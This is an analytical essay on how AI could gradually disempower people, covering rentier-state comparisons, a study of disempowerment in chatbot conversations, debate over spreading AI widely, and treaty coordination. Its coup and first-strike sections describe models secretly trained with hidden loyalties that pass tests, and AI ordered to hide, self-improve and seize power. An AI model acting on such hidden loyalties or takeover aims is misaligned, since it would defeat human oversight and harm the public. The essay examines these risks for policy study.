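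Societies usually use one system to repair a failure in another. A government can restrain a monopoly, and newspapers can expose a corrupt government. In the lorry example, the operators have gained influence over both systems that could repair the failure. No one decided on this, and each step made sense to whoever took it. Chin and colleagues similarly describe humanity's loss of control as a build-up of local delegations that are often rational.

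### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI could put other governments in the same position. In their account, powerful actors invest in ordinary people because it is profitable, and they will invest less when it stops being profitable.

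Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison and add that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are both fairly rich. Saudi Arabia illustrates the premise better than a poor country would, because many of its citizens live comfortably but none can vote the government out, which shows that people can lose influence without losing their income.

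Researchers have tested the link between oil and bad government in hundreds of studies since 2001. Many found that oil helps authoritarian governments survive and increases some kinds of corruption. Haber and Menaldo (2011) disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, which Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations summarised as finding that extracting resources does not make democracy less likely. Other political scientists reran the analysis with the same data and concluded that each side was partly right, because oil seems to have held back democracy only since the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. That would suggest the damage depends on who collects the oil money.

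Institutions also seem to matter. Across 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015, governments tended to be worse at raising taxes when their country's resources were concentrated in a few places, as oil and minerals are. Resources spread across the land had no such effect, and neither did concentrated resources in countries whose institutions already constrained the executive. Data centres are concentrated, more like oil fields than farmland, so the finding is mildly worrying for countries with weak parliaments and mildly reassuring for others.

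In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine count Norway as a rentier state and contrast it with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has enormous mineral wealth and very poor citizens. One reader objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything. The objection is fair. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes wages heavily, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a government stops needing its workers.

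Oil is an imperfect guide to AI in other ways, some of which make AI look worse. Oil money can pay for a police force but can't do its work, so even the richest oil state needs thousands of people to obey it. AI could provide both the money and the labour. Oil states also have neighbours that still depend on their own workers, and these countries export ideas and sometimes put pressure on the states around them. If AI changed most large economies at about the same time, there would be fewer such neighbours.

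*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Outsiders can hack AI systems, and a ruler can't motivate an AI agent with honour or the threat of prison. Automation also creates large numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens. If AI is perfectly obedient, though, the worries about hacking and motivation largely disappear. The disaffected citizens remain, but they endanger a government mainly because its police might side with them, and automating the police could remove that risk.

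### What a week of conversations can show

The best data on AI and disempowerment so far concern individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain wrote the paper while at Anthropic, and two of the other researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who asks what to text a boyfriend, sends the reply word for word and comes back for the next one has handed over a personal decision, whether or not the message was good.

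One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
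| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | about 0.3% |

The rates are low, but a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind. In some of the cases behind these figures, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In others, users came to believe in conspiracies against them and ended relationships over it, and most still believed it when the conversation stopped. The second and third rates are probably too low, because people rarely return to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

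Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, since the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average.

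All this has only limited bearing on institutions. Under the study's definition, a person who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values is fully empowered, even if no employer or government has any use for them. The screening step also removes technical conversations, so if a firm replaced its accountants with Claude, most of the resulting conversations would drop out of the analysis, even though this is the kind of delegation the fourth premise is about. The low rates therefore don't count against the premise, and high rates would not have confirmed it.

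Sharma and colleagues suggest that before people compete with independent AI agents, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their human members' values poorly, a growing share of important work will fit human values less well. The low rates in software suggest that this isn't happening much yet, at least in the field where people use Claude most.

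The thumbs-up finding may matter more in the long run because it suggests that people sometimes like handing over decisions. A company that trained its AI purely on user ratings could therefore end up encouraging them to do so. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's own preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers. The model's scores neither encouraged such answers much nor reliably discouraged them.

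### Measuring influence over an institution

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a more formal measure, though again for one person. In simplified notation, its index is

D(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

where V(alone) is what the person could have achieved with no AI adviser, and E[V(t)] is what she can expect to achieve at time t after relying on one, judged by the goals she started with. If she could have reached 100 alone and now expects 80, the index is 20. The paper attributes the loss mainly to a shrinking fallback: she keeps her goals, but she could secure less and less of what she wants if she ignored the adviser.

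The idea of a fallback applies quite well to institutions. One could ask how much of a tax office's work would still get done if its staff stopped following the AI's recommendations. The rest of the index is harder to apply, because nobody knows what the tax office would have achieved without AI, and citizens disagree about what it should achieve.

Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers track human influence over the economy, culture and politics, but they don't report measurements of their own. One candidate measure is the share of national income that goes to wages. A falling share could show that the economy depends less on workers, but it could also have causes unrelated to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition, even within the armed forces, where chains of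 command are unusually explicit. The paper suggests following the same systems over several years, because the loss at any one moment may be too small to notice.

### Missing steps and missing people

One sceptic finds the whole literature on gradual loss of control hand-wavy because it doesn't say which factors determine whether a world with many powerful AI systems becomes one that people no longer control. AI might manage complexity and coordination better than people do and leave everyone better off. Inequality could grow without humanity as a whole losing control. The sceptic also thinks that companies have become much better at achieving their aims over the past 30 years and that most governments have become more effective. He challenged those who see a decline to name something measurable that has declined. The person he was debating had thought about this for decades and had found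 no satisfying measure.

The complaint is largely justified, because the six claims don't specify how far dependence on people has to fall before people lose influence, or whether they lose it gradually or all at once. But the success of companies isn't good evidence against the claims. The automated firms in the production web achieve their aims very well. The premise is about whether people can still change those aims, and they can become less able to do so even as an organisation becomes more effective.

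Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that the people in these scenarios barely react. He finds that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. History has many examples of people pushing back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

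Jedlička adds that people can respond before the technology arrives. If enough of them expect AI to take over, their reaction may change its course, which he calls a "social singularity". Reactions would also differ between countries. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate more tightly. He therefore expects many different paths rather than one smooth worldwide loss of human control.

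Jedlička is probably right that the slide would not be smooth, but it is less certain that resistance would stop it. Of his own examples, the Luddites lost, and the writers won limits on the use of AI because studios needed scripts. A strike depends on the leverage that would disappear under the fourth premise, so it works best early on. Variety among countries helps only if the cautious ones can stay cautious while others move faster. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt can entrench the order it attacks.

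Another reply is that loyal AI would warn its owners, a point Shulman made about governments and the production web. An AI could also forecast the results of an instruction before carrying it out, so a board that told it to maximise profit within the law would see where that led. This would help a great deal with losses that come from ignorance. It would help less when the owner understands the danger but would suffer too much by acting alone.

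It also matters whom the AI warns. A finance minister's AI might report, accurately, that in twenty years the treasury will no longer need wage earners. Some ministers would be horrified and others relieved, and a loyal AI would help either. Citizens' own AI systems could warn them too, and for now citizens can use their votes and jobs to respond. If the warning came after the jobs had gone, they would have much less chance of changing their position.

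### What would make the loss permanent

People often hand over decisions and take them back later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over its long-term direction and has no realistic way to regain it. Heavy dependence on AI or a long interruption of control would not be enough.

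H, between 0 and 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at a given time. Q is the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently, given that some hazardous process is under way. H has no calibrated scale, but made-up numbers show why it is useful to separate the two. Suppose that people in one country have little influence today, with H at 0.2, but can still hold elections and replace the AI systems their ministries use, so Q is 0.9. In another country H is 0.6, but the police are already automated and the last officials who understand the tax system are about to retire, so Q is only 0.3. The second country is in more danger of permanently losing human influence, although its citizens currently have more of it.

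Q can fall when institutions lose expertise. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that keep moving analysts and money from long-term work to the latest crisis. The experts leave, and below some threshold, rebuilding their knowledge costs more than any institution will pay. The basic process is familiar from offices that have lost the one person who knew an old system. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards, but those numbers are worth little as forecasts because they come from the model's assumptions, not from data about real governments.

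With loyal AI, though, lost expertise may be fairly easy to recover, because the AI could teach people what they had forgotten. Lost authority is a more serious obstacle. If a small group, or nobody in particular, controls the machines that run the tax office and the police, retraining a million citizens would not give them authority over those institutions.

In the past, excluded groups often gained influence because somebody needed them. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, after a war it could not have fought without them. People could not gain influence this way over an institution that no longer needed them. They might still have other ways, such as constitutional rights that courts still enforce, owners who care what happens to everyone else, or a split among the powerful that leads one side to look for popular support. The loss of influence would be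 permanent only if all of these failed and kept failing, and neither Sahoo nor Kulveit and colleagues come close to showing that they would.

People might be able to see that control is becoming harder to recover long before anyone could prove its loss permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki name several things that keep delegation reversible, including effective rights to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Weakening in any of these may be an early sign.

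| Question about an institution | Ordinary delegation | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when people overrule the AI? | The decision takes effect and lasts | Staff can't carry it out, or soon have to undo it |
| Can the institution replace its AI? | It has done so, at a bearable cost | It has no alternative and can't build one |
| Do human reviewers catch mistakes? | They find most errors that auditors plant | They approve nearly everything, planted errors included |
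| What happens if people withhold work, taxes or custom? | The institution suffers and negotiates | It carries on as before |
| Can voters pass a rule that the AI's operators oppose? | Sometimes | Never, even with a large majority |

One bad answer from one institution would be weak evidence that people are losing control. A hospital may be unable to replace its scheduling software for a year and still be firmly under human control. The evidence would be much stronger if many institutions at once gave bad answers to most of the questions for several years running, especially if attempts to fix the problems kept failing.

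Some of these signs are easy to misread. If reviewers never overrule an AI, the AI may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. An institution can find out which by planting errors for the reviewers to catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. A ministry can test whether it could manage without its AI supplier by going without it for a week. This would be expensive and unpopular, and the ministry would learn the most by doing it while the people who used to do the work were still on staff.

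## Whether spreading AI widely keeps power in balance

In the argument so far, the trouble starts with the spread of AI. Many people believe instead that humans will stay in control if everyone has powerful AI, and that the real danger is a few people keeping it for themselves. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg made a prominent case for this view in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*.

### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

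Zuckerberg argues that people want incompatible things, so a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have to favour some people's values over others'. It could not be benevolent to everyone, however well its makers designed it. If a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, or if it controlled itself, everyone else would do worse. He therefore wants each person to have an agent that pursues that person's goals. People with competing interests would then check one another, as well as businesses and governments.

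He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. But if everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side often has more skill and money. Similarly, one person with a monopoly on superintelligent hacking could break into almost any system, but if everyone had the same ability, they would use it to find and fix security holes.

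There are good arguments for spreading AI widely. A tenant with a free superintelligent lawyer would be much better off than one who can't afford a lawyer, even if the landlord had a superintelligent lawyer too. And anyone who would rather leave the most powerful models with a few careful laboratories has to explain what would keep those laboratories careful.

Zuckerberg's courtroom comparison, however, leaves out the judge. Two equally good lawyers cancel out because a judge who works for neither side decides the case, under a law that neither side wrote. Without the judge, there would be no verdict, however persuasive both sides were. The lawyers might not be equal either, since Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and auction extra computing power to those who will pay for it. A landlord with 10,000 flats could buy far more legal research than his tenant. The extra research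 would hardly matter in a dispute over a deposit, but it could decide a long patent case.

The cybersecurity example depends on how good the AI is. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, draws on earlier research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. To see why, suppose a program has 100 holes, and the attacker and defender have equally good AI that finds each hole with the same probability. The attacker can use any hole that he finds and the defender misses. He can expect about one usable hole if the probability is 1%, and 25 if it is 50%. The number falls back to about one only when the probability reaches 99%, and at 99.9% it is about a tenth.

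Giving everyone better AI could therefore make software less secure for some time before making it more secure. Zuckerberg's firmest claim is about the end of this process, when AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he proposes that labs share unfinished models with the government so that it can repair critical systems first. He also says that defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they keep in check, so his balance of power is an unequal one in which the police and the army stay ahead of everyone else.

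### Equal users and one supplier

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, replied to the essay the day it appeared, in a post titled *Zuck's Version of "The Future is for Everyone" Has a Few Small Issues…*. According to Shimabukuro (2026), Goertzel shares the goal but objects that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's machines under Meta's licences, Meta distributes access but keeps the power. "This is home ownership in a company town," he writes. Even if users have equal access, Meta could still impose worse terms on all of them.

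Zuckerberg offers several protections against this. Meta will release some models openly and give personal agents a private mode that even Meta cannot look into. Its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Open models are the most useful of these protections, since people who can run their own copy can leave. The private mode stops Meta from reading an agent's conversations, but not necessarily from changing how the agent behaves. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* makes the related point that advertisers could pay a free assistant's supplier to steer its users. The board is a weaker check than it sounds, because Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so he can presumably replace directors who get in his way.

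People who leave also need somewhere to run their models. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, points out that a few very large cloud companies reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. She thinks companies can dominate people as effectively by controlling computing power as by keeping model weights secret. Goertzel's objection therefore still applies when weights are open, at least for anything that takes many copies of a large model. It would be weaker if people could easily switch between many competing clouds.

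The essay's argument also depends on agents being loyal. Zuckerberg argues that people won't trust agents with sensitive tasks unless those agents serve their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, the problem of aligning AI with individuals must have been solved. But the fact that billions of people use social media doesn't show that it serves their interests. Adoption shows that a product seems useful, but users can be poor judges of when they are losing control, as their ratings of Claude conversations suggested. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out only days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

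### Checks without a decision

Even if every agent were loyal and no supplier had power over its users, a balance of power between rivals would not give them a way to choose a direction together. The ten companies in the earlier game have equal power, but they still can't arrange the restraint they would all prefer.

Zuckerberg compares his balance to the one in democratic institutions, but those institutions do more than check each other. A parliament can pass a law that binds people who voted against it, and a later parliament can repeal it. Competing agents have no equivalent. They can prevent one firm from taking over the freight industry, but competition between freight firms would not slow automation even if most people wanted it slowed.

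Zuckerberg writes that a lead of even two months in the industry is "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American releases by one month could add significant risk to America's leadership. A company that believes this will find it very hard to slow down or wait for others, even if its directors or users want it to.

Zuckerberg's analogy with the economy has another weak point. He says agents would check and compete with each other "in the ways our natural economy behaves", but people have influence in today's economy partly because firms need them as workers. He expects firms to keep needing them. He argues that computing power will always be finite, so it will make little sense to use it to automate existing jobs if people can use it to invent very valuable things.

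This is a respectable economic reason to expect that people will still have jobs, but it is less clear what the jobs would pay. Suppose inventors bid up the price of computing power until the amount needed for a day of bookkeeping costs $300. A human bookkeeper could then charge up to $300 a day. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg says that a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. If so, the same bookkeeping would cost $3, unless demand for computing power had grown enough to push the price back up. Nobody knows whether it would. The bookkeeper's bargaining position would depend on whether new uses for AI raised demand faster than new efficiencies lowered the price, and she has no influence over either.

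### The AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg himself raises the most serious problem for his view. Once AI systems can improve themselves, a laboratory that doesn't let its AI use a substantial amount of computing power to do so will fall behind. But an AI that became 100 times as efficient could command more intelligence than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power, which would make it the single superintelligence his plan is meant to prevent.

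His remedy is to build much more computing power. Meta, other laboratories and the cloud companies would need enough to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals. He also says laboratories should monitor a self-improving AI's objectives carefully and coordinate if they see any sign of harmful behaviour.

On his own figures, a majority of the computing power may not be enough. If a self-improving AI had 1% of the world's chips and used them 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, it would match the other 99%. With 10% of the chips, it would have about 92% of the world's effective computing power. Everyone else would then have to use their chips more than 11 times as efficiently as before to keep a majority. So the remedy works only if laboratories share each improvement soon after their AI finds it, and a laboratory that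 values a two-month lead has a strong reason to delay.

Nothing holds the laboratories to their majority either. One that quietly gave 40% of its chips to self-improvement would pull ahead of one that gave 10%. On coordination, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for "pacing" AI development in September 2026, but Zuckerberg was conspicuously absent, as *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) points out.

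### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Concentrating AI in a few hands also carries risks. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. The group could get control of that AI in several ways.

A head of state could have military and government AI systems obey him personally. Somebody inside an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to himself. The models would behave normally in tests, pass the hidden loyalty on to the successors they help to build, and act on it only after the army depended on them. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is superhuman at hacking, strategy or weapons design, and use it before anyone else catches up.

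Wide distribution protects well against exclusive access, because other people would have comparable AI to defend themselves with. It protects much less against a president who commands the army's robots, since a personal agent can't stop an armed robot. It could also make hidden loyalties more dangerous. If a billion people and most ministries use agents from one supplier, an insider who has tampered with the underlying model can use all of those agents without their owners knowing. Zuckerberg's plan to show the government unfinished models also gives officials a period of exclusive access, which he regards as good for security.

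Some of the remedies require AI that is not perfectly loyal. An AI that refuses to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, can replace some of the protection that reluctant soldiers used to provide. Zuckerberg's view allows this, because he accepts that agents need legal and safety boundaries. In a discussion of the report, one participant adds that a human coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust AI with the takeover and could not easily use people to control it.

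### Whoever attacks first

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, thinks that distributing AI widely could itself lead to a seizure of power. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he supposes that researchers succeed in building AI that follows human orders. He doubts that the first people to have it would stop everyone else from getting it, so in his scenario more and more people get obedient AI that can improve itself. Eventually, one of them orders their AI to hide, improve itself and take over.

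In this scenario, every AI does exactly what its owner asks. The attacker's AI could build self-reproducing factories, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and use them to become more intelligent and develop new weapons. It would attack once it had a method that worked. Herd calls this a non-repeated prisoner's dilemma, like the ten-company game with no later rounds. The victims couldn't retaliate, so people who hope for peace may lose to someone who doesn't.

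John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that if a first strike is so likely to win, early prevention should be feasible too. The first group with such an AI could use the same advantage to stop rivals from building theirs. If it can't, there is little reason to expect a later attacker to succeed against many more rivals.

Herd's answer rests partly on timing. An early AI would have no exotic weapons, so it would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking into them and then monitor the world for new ones. This might fail or set off a nuclear war, and the people in charge of the AI might lack the nerve to try it. By the time AI systems could improve themselves enough to win outright, many people would have them. A government that wants to protect the world also has to avoid destroying it, while Herd's attacker could accept ruining most of it and starting again.

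Wentworth's objection still has force, and Herd moved some way towards it. After the discussion, he added that the danger seemed so obvious that the first groups with such AI would probably try to stop it spreading, even at some risk. He hopes they would declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits. That would avoid the first-strike race by concentrating power in a few hands, but the main worry would then be the methods that Davidson and colleagues describe. Critch also warns in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a system powerful enough to stop every other AI project in the world is too powerful to be safe, so no single actor should attempt it.

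Herd's closest historical comparison is nuclear weapons. The world has survived them so far, but with only nine nuclear-armed states. He thinks it could also survive a handful of superintelligent AI systems under different governments, "but not indefinitely". A commenter on Herd's post suggests instead that every additional nuclear power strengthens deterrence, because everyone else is a natural ally against an aggressor. That is plausible when everyone can see who launched the missiles and somebody is left to retaliate, but it would not deter an attacker who could prepare in secret and disable everyone at once.

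Eli Tyre, whose analysis Herd cites, sets out what such an attack would require. The decisive technology would have to favour either attackers or whoever is more intelligent, and someone would have to be able to develop and use it either cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds it quite believable that such an attack exists because attackers can choose their method, so if ninety-nine kinds of attack are slow, expensive and easy to spot, they will use the hundredth.

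### What makes one power or many safe

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a world with one dominant superintelligence to a world with many, though their comparison is about AI systems that seek power for their own ends. They suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one defeats all the others, humanity has about a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to influence events through alliances, as small countries do. They tentatively conclude that having many superintelligences is safer than having one, unless the superintelligences keep fighting and people die in the crossfire.

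The comparison assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If most of them are copies of three companies' models, or learned from one another's answers, nearly all of them could be aligned, or nearly all could be misaligned. A thousand copies of one model give humanity the same 10% chance as a single copy. "Safety" here also means only that AI doesn't disempower or kill people through conflict, so a peaceful world that nobody could steer would need a separate assessment.

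Their model of whether an attack succeeds is simple. The leader needs time A to prepare an attack. Its rival started later, by a lag L, and needs time D to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if

A < L + D

Suppose a rival is 60 days behind the leader, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. The rival's defence will be ready on day 63, but the leader can strike on day 6. If the rival is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the defence will be ready on day 18 and the attack will fail. With a few days' uncertainty about each figure, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the leader's chance of success at nearly 100% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. Today's open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap lasted, an attack could take almost six months to prepare and still succeed against anyone relying on open models.

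The inequality favours attackers, because a defence that takes exactly as long as an attack always comes too late. Several things could still discourage a leader from attacking. It might not know it is ahead, and so have to consider that someone else may strike first. It might lose valuable trade or face retaliation if its attack failed. It would also have to beat every rival, so each additional one makes victory harder.

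The model assumes that a weaker side can't secure peace by offering concessions, for reasons familiar from the study of war. Each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to bluff. The leader also can't credibly promise to keep a deal, since it could accept concessions this year and attack next year, when it might be stronger. Whether AI could make such promises credible is part of the question of whether holders can make decisions together.

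Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are wary of concluding that the world should have as many AI projects as possible, because more projects would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build dangerous AI, or to find and disable it.

### How many holders, and how strong a defence

Herd worries that having more holders means more potential attackers, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it also means more rivals for an attacker to beat. A rough calculation shows when each effect matters more. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of attacking each year and must defeat every other holder to take over. The table gives the chance per year that somebody succeeds.

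| Chance of beating any one rival | 2 holders | 10 holders | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 1.8% | 3.8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 8.8% | 31% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 9.6% | 63% |

If defence works half the time, Zuckerberg is right that more holders make the world much safer from a takeover. Herd is right if attack is nearly certain to succeed, because each additional holder then increases the danger. In the 90% row, ten holders are more dangerous than two, but a hundred are safer than either, so the spread of AI could make such a world more dangerous before making it safer.

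These figures depend on each rival's defence being independent of the others. If everyone runs the same software, one security flaw may let an attacker into every system. The chance of beating all 99 rivals then equals the chance of beating one, and in the top row, the yearly risk with 100 holders rises from almost nothing to 39%. Wide distribution therefore protects people much better if they use different models on different companies' machines, but a few suppliers now dominate both.

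If attack always wins, keeping the number of holders small only delays the risk. Five holders who each have a 1% chance of attacking per year create a 63% chance of at least one attack over twenty years, the same as a hundred holders create in one year. Those five would also be best placed to carry out a coup at home. Limiting the number of holders makes sense mainly as a way to gain time, and only if other people can inspect what the holders are doing and the holders use that time to make defence easier than attack.

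Harms short of a successful takeover also matter. Even if a hundred holders were almost certain to defeat any attempt to rule the world, one of them could still kill millions in a failed attack.

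## Whether many holders of AI can still decide together

The fifth premise is that the holders of AI will fail to coordinate to stop or redirect the process. If it is false, the argument fails, because companies and governments that can hold one another to agreements can also decide how fast to automate.

Assadi describes three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but almost nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could let separate states or companies enforce such a ban on one another. If defence had a large enough advantage over attack, a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

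Assadi doesn't say how likely he thinks any of these is. He gives a formula for readers' own estimates:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance gets 12.5%. To get below 1%, she would have to give each about 80%. The result is a minimum because a world government might have the power to stop a race but not use it. The calculation assumes that nothing else would stop competition and that humanity survives long enough for the question to matter. A reader who expects a 10% chance of extinction or an AI takeover before then should reduce her answer by a tenth.

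### One government for the world

Political units have grown from bands of hunters to city-states, empires and superpowers, and a single world state would be the next step. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. Assadi adds that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time life on Earth has left.

Countries might create one voluntarily by giving existing bodies more power. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it can't use force.

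A world government might also come about by conquest if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the others. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from 15% to, say, 95%. That figure is too high. Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world, and the same growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Even a country with 95% of world output might not be able to conquer countries with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

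AI could produce this kind of uneven growth if one country automated research well before the rest. It could also make a world government last longer. Human officials die and their successors disagree with them, whereas AI systems could enforce the same laws indefinitely, and operators could restore an earlier copy of any system whose goals drifted. If the government were bad, its lasting longer would be a disaster. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that a global totalitarian state could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi thinks multilateral coordination may be more promising to promote.

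### A singleton that people share

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world government is one possible form of singleton, but there are others. Bostrom thought that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, more likely than not.

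A dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic whose citizens pursued very different goals. A singleton might not even need a government. Suppose many people and firms adopted a moral code that told them to favour others who followed it. If they could tell who was complying, outsiders would have a selfish reason to join, and the code might spread to everyone. Bostrom would call the result a singleton if it was enough to coordinate the whole world, but it also looks like Assadi's multilateral coordination. It was similarly hard to say whether the United States was one state or thirteen between 1781 and 1789.

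A singleton can therefore be a shared institution, but people might not be able to change it. Voters could replace its leaders and still be unable to leave it or break it up, and Bostrom thinks surveillance could make a singleton permanently stable. Collective steering includes the ability to change direction later, so founders who made their institution impossible to amend would be deciding for everyone born afterwards. Bostrom also warns that a failing singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its emigrants or show it a better way to live. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it for this reason.

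### Ten parties and a hundred

People can also enforce rules on one another without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting places, then each boat moved along one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored this themselves, which was fairly easy because anyone who took the wrong spot was likely to meet the person whose turn it was.

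Agreements get harder to keep as the number of parties grows. Suppose each party has a 98% chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others, and a single breach ruins the agreement. The chance that every party complies that year is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, with ten parties, but only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, with a hundred equally trustworthy ones.

Real agreements usually have some protection against breaches. The table shows the chance that this agreement survives the year if penalties halve the number of attempted breaches, if inspectors stop nine attempts in ten, or if it can tolerate a few breaches.

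| Terms of the agreement | 10 parties | 100 parties |
|---|---|---|
| One breach ruins it | 82% | 13% |
| Penalties | 90% | 37% |
| Inspections | 98% | 82% |
| Penalties and inspections | 99% | 90% |
| No enforcement, but it survives up to five breaches | over 99% | 98% |

Enforcement matters even more over time. Ten parties with no enforcement have about a 2% chance of going twenty years without a breach, compared with 82% if they have both penalties and inspections.

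Tolerating some breaches helps a large group most, but whether an agreement can do so depends on how much damage a breach causes. The ozone layer can recover even if a few factories cheat, but a limit on self-improving AI might fail if one laboratory breaks it and gets far enough ahead. Breaches can also cluster, since a rumour that one laboratory has cheated could lead several others to cheat. An agreement that can survive five isolated breaches may collapse if they all happen in the same month.

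Perhaps a dozen companies can now get within a year of the frontier, so an agreement about training the best models is closer to the ten-party case. But open models trail by about six months. If the leading laboratories stopped at some limit for longer than that, developers outside the agreement would reach that limit too. The agreement would then have to include more parties or restrict who can buy large numbers of chips.

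### What AI could do for a treaty

Private information and promises that nobody can trust can prevent a treaty about AI, just as they can prevent a weaker side from avoiding war by making concessions. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by dividing the disputed land 60–40, but the extra land might make the favoured country stronger, and it could then demand more.

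New technology could help laboratories show compliance while protecting private information. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A laboratory might use one to show that a training run stayed within a limit while keeping the model's design secret. AI inspectors could read confidential code and logs, report only whether the laboratory had complied, and then erase what they had read.

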